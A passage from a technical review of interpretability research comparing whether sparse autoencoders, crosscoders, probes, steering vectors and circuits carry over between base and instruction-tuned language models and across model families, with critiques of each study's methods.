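The results for the first three pairs exclude about 0.2% of tokens because their activations are many times larger than normal. In Mistral's base model, these tokens are mostly beginning-of-text markers, with some newlines and paragraph symbols. In its instruct model, they are split about evenly between these markers and newlines.

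Such tokens strongly affect explained variance because it uses squared distances. If one token in 500 has an activation 50 times as long as the others, that token accounts for 83% of the total squared length. When the researchers put these tokens back, the base SAE's explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the Mistral instruct model and from 59.2% to −160.2% in the Qwen instruct model. The native SAEs' scores barely changed, because they had learned to reconstruct their own model's extreme activations.

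Extreme activations can also make an SAE look better than it is. If they put 99% of a layer's variance along one direction, an SAE that reproduces that direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still has an explained variance of 99.7%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also measures reconstruction after removing the direction with the most variance from both the activations and the reconstructions. In a swap test, it is safest to report results with and without the extreme tokens and to check how the SAE's developers treated them. The Qwen team, for example, filtered them out when training the Qwen-Scope SAEs, so those SAEs were not trained to reconstruct their activations.

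### Repairing a base SAE

A little more training closes most of the gap in explained variance between the base SAE and the native SAE. The researchers trained the Mistral base SAE on the instruct model's activations for another 5 million tokens of web text, compared with 800 million to train each SAE from scratch. With the extreme tokens included, its explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the native SAE's 69.4%, and it used fewer active features (86 against 101). For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens raised the base SAE's explained variance from −160.2% to 74.2%, against 76.2% for the native SAE.

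An SAE trained from scratch on the same 5 million tokens might also have done fairly well, and the researchers didn't report that control. Without it, the result doesn't establish that nearly all the base model's features survived tuning and needed only a small adjustment. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some reason to think that training from scratch could work with so little data. Its SAEs recovered 97.2% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 97.7% after 50 million. However, they had nearly 2,000 active features per token, which makes reconstruction much easier than it is with 86.

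Google has since adopted this shortcut. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Google started each instruct SAE as a copy of the base SAE, then trained it further on the instruct model's replies to real user prompts. This makes it easy to compare a feature before and after tuning, because the two SAEs begin with the same list of features.

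The same shortcut makes these SAEs a poor choice for testing narrowing. If the instruct model has lost a feature, the copied SAE will rarely activate that feature during further training, so the feature will hardly change. The SAE could then still reconstruct the feature when moved back to the base model, and backward transfer would look good even though the instruct model had lost it. A swap test needs instruct SAEs that were trained independently. For Qwen3-1.7B, one could pair the base SAEs in Qwen-Scope with those from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), although their training settings differ.

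### Separating a change of text from a change of model

Conversations differ from web text, so an SAE trained on a base model processing web text may do badly on an instruct model processing conversations, even if tuning changed nothing inside the model. Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of tuning in six pairs of base and instruct models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They trained SAEs on the base models with web text, then changed one thing at a time.

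Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the instruct model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 points. Most of the apparent transfer loss therefore came from the change of text rather than from instruction tuning. Both increases were very small for the Qwen2.5 models.

Switching from the base model to the instruct model reduced explained variance more in the earlier tests. On web text, the base SAE explained 7.2 points less variance in Mistral's instruct model than in its base model, and 15.2 points less in Qwen1.5's. The earlier tests also used different text, models and types of SAE, any of which could explain the larger drop. Galichin and colleagues didn't test the instruct models on web text, which would have helped show whether the kind of text mattered.

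They also trained native SAEs on the instruct models' activations on conversations, and the base SAEs fell about 9 points short of these. The native SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base SAEs, so the gap would probably be wider with equal training. The gap also combines the effects of training on the right model and training on the right kind of text. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations would separate these effects.

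To find out why base SAEs transfer, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then compared the base SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

explained ratio = ‖x_instruct − x̂_instruct‖² / ‖x_instruct − x_base‖²

The ratio's numerator and denominator are both averages over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was, on average, closer to the instruct model's activation than the base model's activation was. The SAE had therefore captured at least some of what had changed between the two models.

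Galichin and colleagues also divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. Since each SAE uses 100 features per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 active features. They interpret this difference in active features as evidence of feature drift.

That may well be right, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. It was measured only on tokens where the activations had moved a lot, so some turnover was bound to appear. A TopK SAE can also swap one feature for a similar one after a small change in its input. Adding random changes of the same size to the base model's activations would show how much turnover comes from the size of the change alone. And a base SAE can describe the instruct model only in terms of base features, so if tuning had created a new feature, the SAE would approximate it with a combination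 of old ones, which would look like drift.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) tested base and native SAEs on 1,024 responses from the Gemma 2 9B instruct model. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the native ones but fell further behind them on explained variance. They tentatively suggest that tuning mostly gives old features new weights and also adds some conversational features that have little effect on the next token. The base SAEs would miss the added features, which would lower explained variance without raising the loss much.

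These results don't rule out that instruction tuning deleted features, because neither Galichin and colleagues nor Lieberum and colleagues report applying a sparse autoencoder trained on an instruct model to its base model.

### The deepest layer

*DLM-Scope* (2026) tests SAE reuse in both directions, from base to instruct and from instruct to base, on a diffusion language model called Dream-7B. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many passes, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruct versions of Dream-7B, at six layers from layer 1 to layer 27.

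In the instruct model, the base SAE and the native SAE behaved almost identically at every layer except the deepest, layer 27, where the base SAE added more loss, especially on the instruct model's own replies. In the base model, the two SAEs added similar amounts of loss across the layers.

So the base SAE lacked something that the instruct model used in its deepest layer, while the instruct SAE still worked well on the base model. That is what one would expect if tuning added features to that layer and deleted few. However, this is only one model pair. The loss is also harder to interpret in this kind of model, because inserting an SAE into an early layer sometimes reduces it. Wang and colleagues also calculate explained variance without subtracting the average activation, so an SAE scores higher for reproducing the average, and their percentages aren't comparable with the others in this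 section.

Other tests mostly avoided the last layers. The first three pairs used middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues stopped about three quarters of the way through. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), however, applied a Qwen3-1.7B base SAE to the last layer of the instruct model, where the SAE explained only 50% of the variance. An earlier version of the check gave 82%, but it used activations from four layers earlier. The paper had no native SAE for comparison, so the 50% may partly reflect a layer that is hard for any SAE to reconstruct. Still, the result is consistent with Wolfram and Schein's finding that the late layers of Gemma-2-9B and its instruct version differed most on instructions.

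### Crosscoders

A swap test measures how much an SAE misses but doesn't identify the missing features. Training a separate SAE on each model and matching their features is unreliable, because two SAEs can divide the same activations differently. A crosscoder avoids this matching by learning one dictionary for both models.

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of the base and instruct models together and computes one activation fⱼ for each feature j. Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both activations:

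x̂_base = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ_base + b_base

x̂_instruct = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ_instruct + b_instruct

If only the instruct model uses a feature, the feature's base direction should shrink to zero, since it doesn't help to rebuild the base activations. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_instruct‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_instruct‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A Δ near 1 suggests that a feature exists only in the instruct model, a Δ near 0 suggests that it exists only in the base model, and a Δ around 0.5 suggests that both models share it. In early crosscoders, features formed clear groups at all three values, which seemed to show directly what tuning had added and removed.

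### Features that only looked new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* showed that many of the apparently new features were already in the base model. To keep the number of active features low, the training loss for early crosscoders included a penalty proportional to fⱼ · (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_instruct‖). This penalty can make a feature that was already in the base model look new in two ways.

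First, the penalty on length can erase a weak direction. Suppose a feature has strength s in one model, and the crosscoder learns a direction of length d that minimizes (s − d)² + λd, with fⱼ fixed at 1. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, a feature of strength 1 in the instruct model gets a length of 0.7, but if its strength in the base model is 0.3, it gets a length of 0 there. Δ is then 1, although the feature is 30% as strong in the base model as in the instruct model. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

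The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. It is exactly the same for one shared feature with a direction in each model as for two features that each have a direction in only one model. The crosscoder may therefore list the same concept twice, once as new and once as lost, which is called latent decoupling. The researchers found such pairs in their crosscoder, with directions that had a cosine similarity of 1. These pairs matter as much for the narrowing hypothesis as the false new features do, because the base-only feature in each pair looks like something that tuning deleted.

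Their check, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of a supposedly new feature's instruct direction that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β_base / β_instruct is near 0 if only the instruct model has the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, it would be 0.3. To identify which artifact is responsible, the same calculation is applied separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. The feature appears in the missed part after shrinkage and in the reconstructed part after decoupling.

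The researchers trained a crosscoder of the early kind on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version. Most of the 3,176 features it classified as instruct-only failed the check. They then trained another with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty on length with a limit on how many features it keeps, choosing the strongest across a batch of text. Splitting a shared feature takes up an extra one of those limited places. Most of this crosscoder's instruct-only features passed the check, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, jokes and the requested length of an answer. The artifacts also appeared in crosscoders for Llama 3 models and for models tuned with reinforcement learning.

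To see whether these features matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the instruct model's remaining layers. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, adding the top half removed 50% of the difference from the instruct model's normal output over the first few tokens of a reply, and adding the bottom half removed 6%. Adding every feature in the dictionary removed 78% over those tokens and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did, so even a corrected crosscoder gives an incomplete list of what tuning changed.

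It also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active on new inputs. Both models share one activation fⱼ for each feature, so if tuning makes an old feature active on questions where it was inactive in the base model, the crosscoder may need a separate instruct-only feature for those questions. Some of the features that passed the check could therefore be the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

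The researchers left the base-only features largely unexplored, although these features would reveal narrowing. A BatchTopK crosscoder might also miss some of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that shared features tend to take up most of a crosscoder's limited capacity because they help reconstruct both models' activations, so the crosscoder rarely learns features specific to a fine-tuned model. The same reasoning applies to features that only the base model has.

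*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) deals with this by reserving part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model, for example 5% per model. The paper compares a Qwen model with a Llama model, but the method would work equally well on a base model and its instruct version. The reserved places will probably fill up whether or not tuning deleted anything, so latent scaling would still have to be run in reverse on each base-only feature to check that its direction has disappeared from the instruct model.

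## Carrying probes, steering directions and circuits between a base model and its instruct model

SAE tests cover thousands of features at once but reveal little about any one of them. People who monitor or steer a model usually care about a single concept, such as whether the model treats a statement as true, and have to decide whether to build their probe or steering direction in the base model or the instruct model. The best choice depends on the concept. A base model is a good source for truthfulness, for example, while an instruct model is often a better source for directions that make a model follow instructions.

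Du and colleagues ran a broad set of these tests, comparing Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with their instruct versions and with versions that had only been through SFT.

### Where models store facts

To map where a model holds a fact, Du and colleagues took a true and a false statement that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the true statement and saved its vector at every layer and token. They then ran it on the false statement, replacing one vector at a time with the saved vector from the same layer and token. If the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location carried information about the fact. They scored each location by log[P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)] after the replacement.

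The base and instruct maps were almost the same. In both models, the places that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlation between the two maps was 0.98 to 1.00 across seven Llama datasets, one of them drawn from the SFT data. Results for Mistral were similar, except on one dataset, where its SFT version performed too badly for the method to work.

These correlations make the maps look more similar than they are. Before computing them, Du and colleagues divided the range of scores into 20 bins and set the lower ten to zero, so all the unimportant places agree exactly. Suppose only ten of a map's 500 places matter, five with a score of 1 and five with a score of 0.5. If tuning swapped the scores of these two groups, the correlation would still be 0.80. In the Llama maps, the largest difference at any place was between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending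 on the dataset and the version. Tuning therefore kept facts in the same general area but sometimes changed how much a given place mattered.

Two models can also store a fact in the same place but represent it differently. Du and colleagues tested this by copying vectors between models, and copying worked much better from the base model to the post-trained model than in reverse. They present these results as heat maps without success rates, so it's hard to say how often copies in the reverse direction failed. A copied vector also carries everything else the model represents at that token, so some of these copies may have failed because the base model's later layers couldn't handle something unrelated to the fact.

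The forward copies show that the post-trained model can still use the base model's representation of a fact in its later layers, but not that its earlier layers still produce that representation. Applying a base-model probe to the instruct model's activations tests more directly whether they do.

### The truthfulness direction

Du and colleagues computed the truthfulness direction at the last token of each statement, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. They used six datasets, on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, training each probe on five and testing it on the sixth. A probe therefore had to work on a new subject even when it stayed in its own model. Averaging their results over the six datasets gives:

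| Probe from | Tested in | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 89.5% | 86.3% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| Base | Instruct | 93.2% | 89.0% |

On individual datasets, the base probe scored between 2.3 points below and 3.8 points above the native probe in Llama's instruct model. In Mistral's, it scored between 0.2 points below and 4.7 points above. The base model is thus at least as good a source of probes as the instruct model.

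In Llama, the model a probe was tested on mattered more than the model it was trained on. The same base probes scored 3.7 points higher on the instruct model than on the base model, although two thirds of that gain came from the cities dataset. In both families, probes trained and tested on the same model did slightly better on new subjects in the instruct models than in the base models, the opposite of what would be expected if tuning had narrowed the representation of truth. However, all six datasets consist of short factual statements, so the test covers new subjects but not new kinds of text, where Laubrock's authorship probes failed.

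Steering gave the same picture. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the truthfulness direction to change the model's verdict on a statement. For false statements, they measured the effect as

intervention effect = (D′ − D) / (1 − D)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before steering and D′ is the same average afterwards. If steering moves D from −0.80 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.80, or 0.8. In the post-trained models, the base direction did at least as well as the native one in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the two never differed by more than 0.04. For example, either direction made Llama's instruct model answer "TRUE" with 94% probability to the claim that Paris is in China.

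Du and colleagues also investigated why post-trained models often differ from base models in how confident they are. They examined entropy neurons, which are neurons in the last layer that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the change in confidence must come from somewhere else.

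### Directions for following instructions

Base models learn many facts in pretraining but get less training in how to behave like an assistant. The instruct model can be the better source of steering directions for assistant behaviour. Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction transfers from post-trained models to base models but transfers poorly the other way.

There is more evidence on following instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied function vectors, which make a model do a task that its prompt doesn't mention. They built each vector in three steps:

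1. They gave the model prompts containing an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They added up the average outputs of the 20 heads that raised it most.

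Researchers tested each instruction vector by giving the model only an input such as "Egypt", with no instruction, and adding the vector about a third of the way through the network. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models.

When Davidson and colleagues put the instruct models' vectors into the corresponding base models, accuracy in three of the base models rose nearly to the instruct models' level. The Llama 3.2 base models did not improve or got slightly worse. The three that improved had been limited by their own vectors, since they could do the tasks when given better ones.

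Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors from prompts with solved examples instead of instructions, and these worked well in both base and post-trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the top 20 attention heads were the same for examples and instructions, both before and after tuning. The other instruction heads were several layers deeper than the example heads in the base models and at about the same depth in the post-trained ones. The researchers conclude that post-training leaves the mechanism for learning from examples unchanged and develops another for instructions. In OLMo 2, SFT and DPO each made the instruction vectors more effective, while the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect.

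The base models' poor results may be partly due to where the researchers added the vectors. If a vector comes from heads deep in the network, adding it a third of the way through may be too early. That depth seemed particularly bad for Llama-3.1-8B's base model. Choosing the best layer for each model raised the scores but didn't change the overall pattern.

An earlier experiment had already found an instruct model to be the better source. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compared activations for the same request with and without an added instruction, such as to answer in JSON. The average difference, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u. They then steered with

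h′ = h + c·u, where c = z̄ − h·u

Here z̄ is the average value of h·u when the prompt contains the instruction. The formula moves an activation along u to where it would normally be if the user had asked for JSON.

Stolfo and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 2B base model produced the requested format more often when steered with the instruct model's directions than with its own, whether or not the prompt also contained the instruction. The instruct model's directions helped the 9B base model too, but Stolfo and colleagues don't report that they worked better than the base model's own. One possible reason for the 2B result is that the researchers measured activations at the end of the request, where the base model may not yet be preparing a reply. Adding a cue such as "Answer:" to the base model's prompts would test this.

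Both studies compared directions from two sources in the same base model, so the differences can't come from one target being easier to steer. But neither study tested the base model's directions in the instruct model. The results are consistent with either a faint signal already in the base model or a feature that tuning added.

A base model may need very little modification to behave like an assistant. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an experiment that froze Qwen3-4B-Base and used gradient descent to find vectors to add at each layer. One of the best runs used 1,250 conversations to train about 276,000 parameters, compared with the model's 4 billion. The steered model answered questions, called itself an AI assistant and usually managed six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's turns too. It came close to the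 instruct model on 25 tasks judged by another language model.

These vectors were the same for every input, so the content of each answer had to come from the frozen base model. That suggests most of what an assistant needs was already in the base model. But Qwen3 may be an unusually favourable case, because at least one of its base models can already follow a chat template.

### The same task in different prompt formats

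A steering direction is more useful if it works on prompts unlike those that produced it. Nadaf (2026) tested whether steering directions do so in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Each task had eight templates, ranging from "The opposite of {X} is" to "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf built a vector from each template by subtracting the average activation on prompts without solved examples from the average on prompts with them. Testing each vector on the other seven templates gave 56 pairs per task, or 4,032 across three base models and their instruct versions.

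| Model family | Accuracy on templates of a different style, base → instruct | Average drop from a vector's own template to others, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% → 66% | 4.3 → 3.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% → 74% | 2.4 → 1.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42% → 48% | 5.8 → 4.1 points |

The instruct models scored higher in every family. But Nadaf tested each vector only in the model it came from, so we can't tell from the scores whether the instruct models were better sources of vectors or easier to steer. The instruct models were also somewhat better at the tasks without steering. In Llama, average accuracy without steering was 22% for the base model and 27% for the instruct model. With steering on a vector's own template, it was 47% for the base model and 68% for the instruct model, so the 5-point gap without steering explains only part of the 21-point gap with it.

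The drop between templates is a better test of narrowing because it compares each model with itself. If tuning had tied the task representations to particular formats, the drop should have grown, but it shrank slightly in all three families. The averages leave out tasks on which steering barely worked. In Llama and Gemma, more tasks qualified in the instruct model, so the base and instruct averages cover different sets of tasks. In Mistral, the same nine tasks qualified in both models, and the drop still shrank. All the templates were plain text, so the experiment doesn't cover the difference between ordinary prose and a chat template.

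Some of Nadaf's other results show why failing to read information from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the information was lost. The logit lens applies a model's own output layer to an intermediate activation to see whether the right answer is among the ten most likely tokens. For the colours of objects, Gemma's best logit lens score fell from 73% in the base model to 6% in the instruct model, yet its best steering accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. In Llama, tuning made the colours easier for the output layer to read, raising the logit lens score from 2% to 39%.

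Nadaf also trained a more flexible probe, a small neural network, to read the colours. It had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but another network trained on shuffled labels did at least as well in all six models, so the result doesn't show where the colours were. With so few colours to choose from, both networks could score well by learning which colours were common. Comparisons of probes in a base and an instruct model need this control, because a high score in both could otherwise look like successful transfer.

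### Circuits for anchoring bias

A concept can keep its direction while the route by which it affects the answer changes. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for such changes in anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They put a sentence about a slot machine showing a low or high number before each of 100 factual questions with nine possible answers. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. For each prompt they computed

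m = logit(correct answer) − logit(answer that matches the anchor)

where a logit is the model's score for an answer before it converts the scores to probabilities. Anchoring makes m smaller.

They treated each model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and MLP blocks, with connections between them. After estimating how much each connection contributed to the change in m, they kept the strongest ones as a circuit. To test the circuit, they ran the control prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the anchored prompt. The circuit's score is its faithfulness:

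faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m when anchored) / (m in the control − m when anchored)

If m is 3 in the control and 1 when anchored, a circuit that keeps it at 2.6 has a faithfulness of 0.8. With the strongest 5% of connections, Owusu and colleagues got the following results:

| Tested in | Low anchor: own circuit | Low anchor: circuit from the paired model | High anchor: own circuit | High anchor: circuit from the paired model |
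|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

For low anchors, circuits lost much of their faithfulness when moved from instruct to base in both families and from base to instruct in Llama. Qwen's base circuit changed m by almost twice the full difference in the instruct model. This is no better than a faithfulness of 1, because the circuit has probably left out connections that normally move m the other way. High-anchor circuits transferred much better. Circuits from the instruct models were at least as faithful in the base models as the base models' own, while circuits from the base models fell somewhat short in the instruct models.

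The low-anchor results are also less reliable. Llama's instruct circuit for low anchors scored 0.41 in its own model, while the same model's high-anchor circuit scored 0.81 on the same low-anchor test. A native circuit with such a low score is a poor upper bound for a transferred one. In Llama's base model, the low anchor changed m by 0.12 on average, so an error of 0.03 in m would change faithfulness by 0.25. Recovery is unstable for the same reason when the native effect is small.

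The base and instruct circuits shared about 65% of their connections. When Owusu and colleagues averaged faithfulness over circuits of every size, capping scores at 1, the transferred circuits scored at least 0.90, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random connections. Tuning seems to have changed which connections matter most within a largely shared set. Someone who wants to reduce anchoring by editing a few connections would therefore need to find the most important ones again after tuning, even though the broader circuit carries over.

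### Steering a reasoning-distilled model

Two models tuned from the same base can respond very differently to steering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model of the same architecture trained to imitate a stronger model's written-out reasoning. They used questions that tend to trigger known biases in people, such as ignoring how common something is, and took a steering direction from a linear probe for the bias.

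On the three kinds of question that most often misled the models, the instruct model gave the tempting wrong answer 31% of the time at one extreme of steering and 69% at the other. In the reasoning model, the same kind of steering at four layers had no consistent effect. At layer 31, for instance, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points across all the strengths tested.

A linear probe could still detect the bias in the reasoning model, so the failure doesn't mean training had removed the information. The steering may have been too weak, since Liu and Sreedhar didn't calibrate its strength to the reasoning model. The model also writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives it more chances to correct for constant steering. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out other kinds of steering, and Ward and colleagues made a reasoning model backtrack by steering it with a direction from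 its base model.

### Which concepts transfer, and in which direction

| Concept | Base tool in the instruct model | Instruct tool in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, by copying vectors | Nearly always works | Often fails |
| Truthfulness | As good as the native tool | Missing from the main tests |
| Following instructions | Not tested | Beats the native tool in some models |
| High-anchor circuits | 66% to 82% of native faithfulness | At least as faithful as the native circuit |
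| Low-anchor circuits | 41% in Llama; overshoots in Qwen | 32% to 60% of native faithfulness |

For truthfulness and instructions, the better source is plausibly whichever model represents the concept more clearly. Pretraining already gives a model a clear representation of truth, so tuning has little to improve. A base model represents instructions less clearly, and post-training strengthens that representation or builds a new one. The anchoring results need a different explanation, because both models show the bias and share most of the circuit. Tuning there mainly changed how much the model relies on each connection.

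These results look more like added representations and changes in how the model uses existing ones than like lost representations. If a representation were lost, the base tool and the native tool should both fail in the instruct model, which didn't happen in any of these experiments. The closest case was Llama's low-anchor circuit, where the native circuit was also weak, but larger circuits recovered most of the effect in both models.

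This is weaker evidence against narrowing than it may seem, because researchers have mostly chosen concepts that a good assistant needs. Keeping track of truth and instructions often helps a model fit its instruction data. The hypothesis predicts the greatest losses for concepts that are rarely useful for fitting those data, such as the difference between Danish and Norwegian or the style of an old legal document. A researcher could test this by fitting separate probes for several such concepts in each model and checking whether the instruct model's probes do worse.

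## Carrying directions between different model families

If instruction tuning makes representations less general, directions found in an instruct model should also work less well in models from other families. A direction can usually be copied unchanged between a base model and its own instruct version. Models from different families don't share coordinates for their activations, and the activations often differ in length (4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B). Researchers therefore have to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's before they can transfer a direction, and a direction that works in the first model can fail in the second because the map is inaccurate.

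### Fitting a map by ridge regression

To fit a map, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and keeps one vector per text from each, usually the last token's. The source model's vectors form the rows of a matrix X and the target model's form the rows of Y. After subtracting each matrix's average row, which leaves X_c and Y_c, ridge regression looks for the matrix W that minimizes

‖Y_c − X_c W‖² + λ‖W‖²

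and the answer has a closed form:

W = (X_cᵀX_c + λI)⁻¹ X_cᵀY_c

The first term is the error in predicting the target's activations. The second penalizes large weights, because there are often fewer texts than dimensions, in which case many matrices fit the texts perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues chose λ from 11 values by leave-one-out error, which measures how well a map predicts the activations for each text when fitted on all the others. None of this requires labeled texts.

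The map sends an activation x to (x − μ_X)W + μ_Y, where μ_X and μ_Y are the average activations of the source and target models. Many directions are differences between two average activations, such as those for positive and negative reviews. Mapping the two averages in such a difference and then subtracting cancels μ_X and μ_Y, so a difference δ becomes δW, which is then rescaled to length 1. Other probes have to go through the reverse map, as explained earlier.

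### From small models to large ones

Mapping should be easiest within one family, where the models share a tokenizer and similar training data. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that such models represent the same underlying features, each in its own smaller space, so a linear map plus an offset should convert representations between any two of them. They fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B and used it to transfer steering vectors to the larger model. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the 9B model's preferences under a transferred vector correlated strongly with its preferences under its own vector.

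The maps for base models were fitted on ten million tokens of general text. For instruct models, a third of the data was chat, because activations depend heavily on the kind of text. The map's offset was also added to each carried vector, although it should cancel when the vector is a difference. Because the offset is unrelated to the concept, adding it may have introduced some noise.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, jointly trained maps in both directions between pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models, with a penalty when the two maps failed to invert each other. To test a map, they ran text through one model's early layers, mapped the resulting activations and ran them through the other model's later layers. The loss was 3.28 when mapping from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36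 for the 9B. Mapping the 2B model's activations to the 9B model and back raised the 2B model's loss by less than 1%, so the map to the larger model had kept almost everything in them. The larger model's later layers probably depend on something missing from the smaller model's activations.

Because both maps are linear apart from an offset, they can carry a whole sparse autoencoder. The larger model's activation goes down through one map, through the small model's SAE, and back up through the other. Multiplying the matrices together gives a new SAE for the larger model:

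W_enc′ = P↓ W_enc, W_dec′ = W_dec P↑

Here P↓ and P↑ are the matrices that map down and up, and the biases change similarly. A carried SAE can only use as many dimensions as the smaller model has. In the Gemma pair it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained, so it could not replace an SAE trained directly on the target model. But it was a good starting point for training. An SAE for the larger Pythia model that started from a carried one reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the maps.

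Single directions transferred more easily. A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model's mapped activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Chen and colleagues also transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language. For most languages, the transferred vectors worked either well or hardly at all, and they tended to work better for more common languages.

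GPT-2's SAE features followed a similar pattern. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred, while features for particular subjects tended to either transfer well or fail. All these models had only been pretrained, though Gemma's pretraining may have included some instruction data. A rare or specific concept can therefore fail to transfer even without instruction tuning.

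### From one family to another

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors for eleven concepts between the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used ordinary least squares to fit maps between the models' representations. When they fitted a map on texts about the concept itself, the carried vectors often steered the target model better than its own vectors did.

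They then fitted the maps on texts about a different concept and reported that steering failed in only 17 of 216 cases, but they counted any improvement over no steering as a success. The happiness results, which another language model scored from 0 to 10, show how much that count leaves out. Each cell for carried vectors gives the results from the two other models.

| Target | No steering | Own vector | Carried, map fitted on happiness texts | Carried, map fitted on another concept |
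|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16, 8.92 | 6.34, 5.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32, 7.66 | 3.88, 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34, 7.72 | 6.68, 7.72 |

All twelve carried vectors worked better than no steering, but average recovery is about 108% with the matching map and 42% with the other map, where single results range from 2% to 112%. Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength for this concept by hand, so individual numbers could shift, but the drop is large. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also carried steering vectors between models through learned maps, and used autoencoders to map between base and fine-tuned models.

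Probes seem to lose less than steering directions when the map between models is mediocre. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports tests on three instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' performance above chance, while carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

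Some of this difference comes from the scale. The native probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scale the score barely changes even when the two classes become much less separated. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps were also less accurate on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral texts, which probably explains part of the loss in steering.

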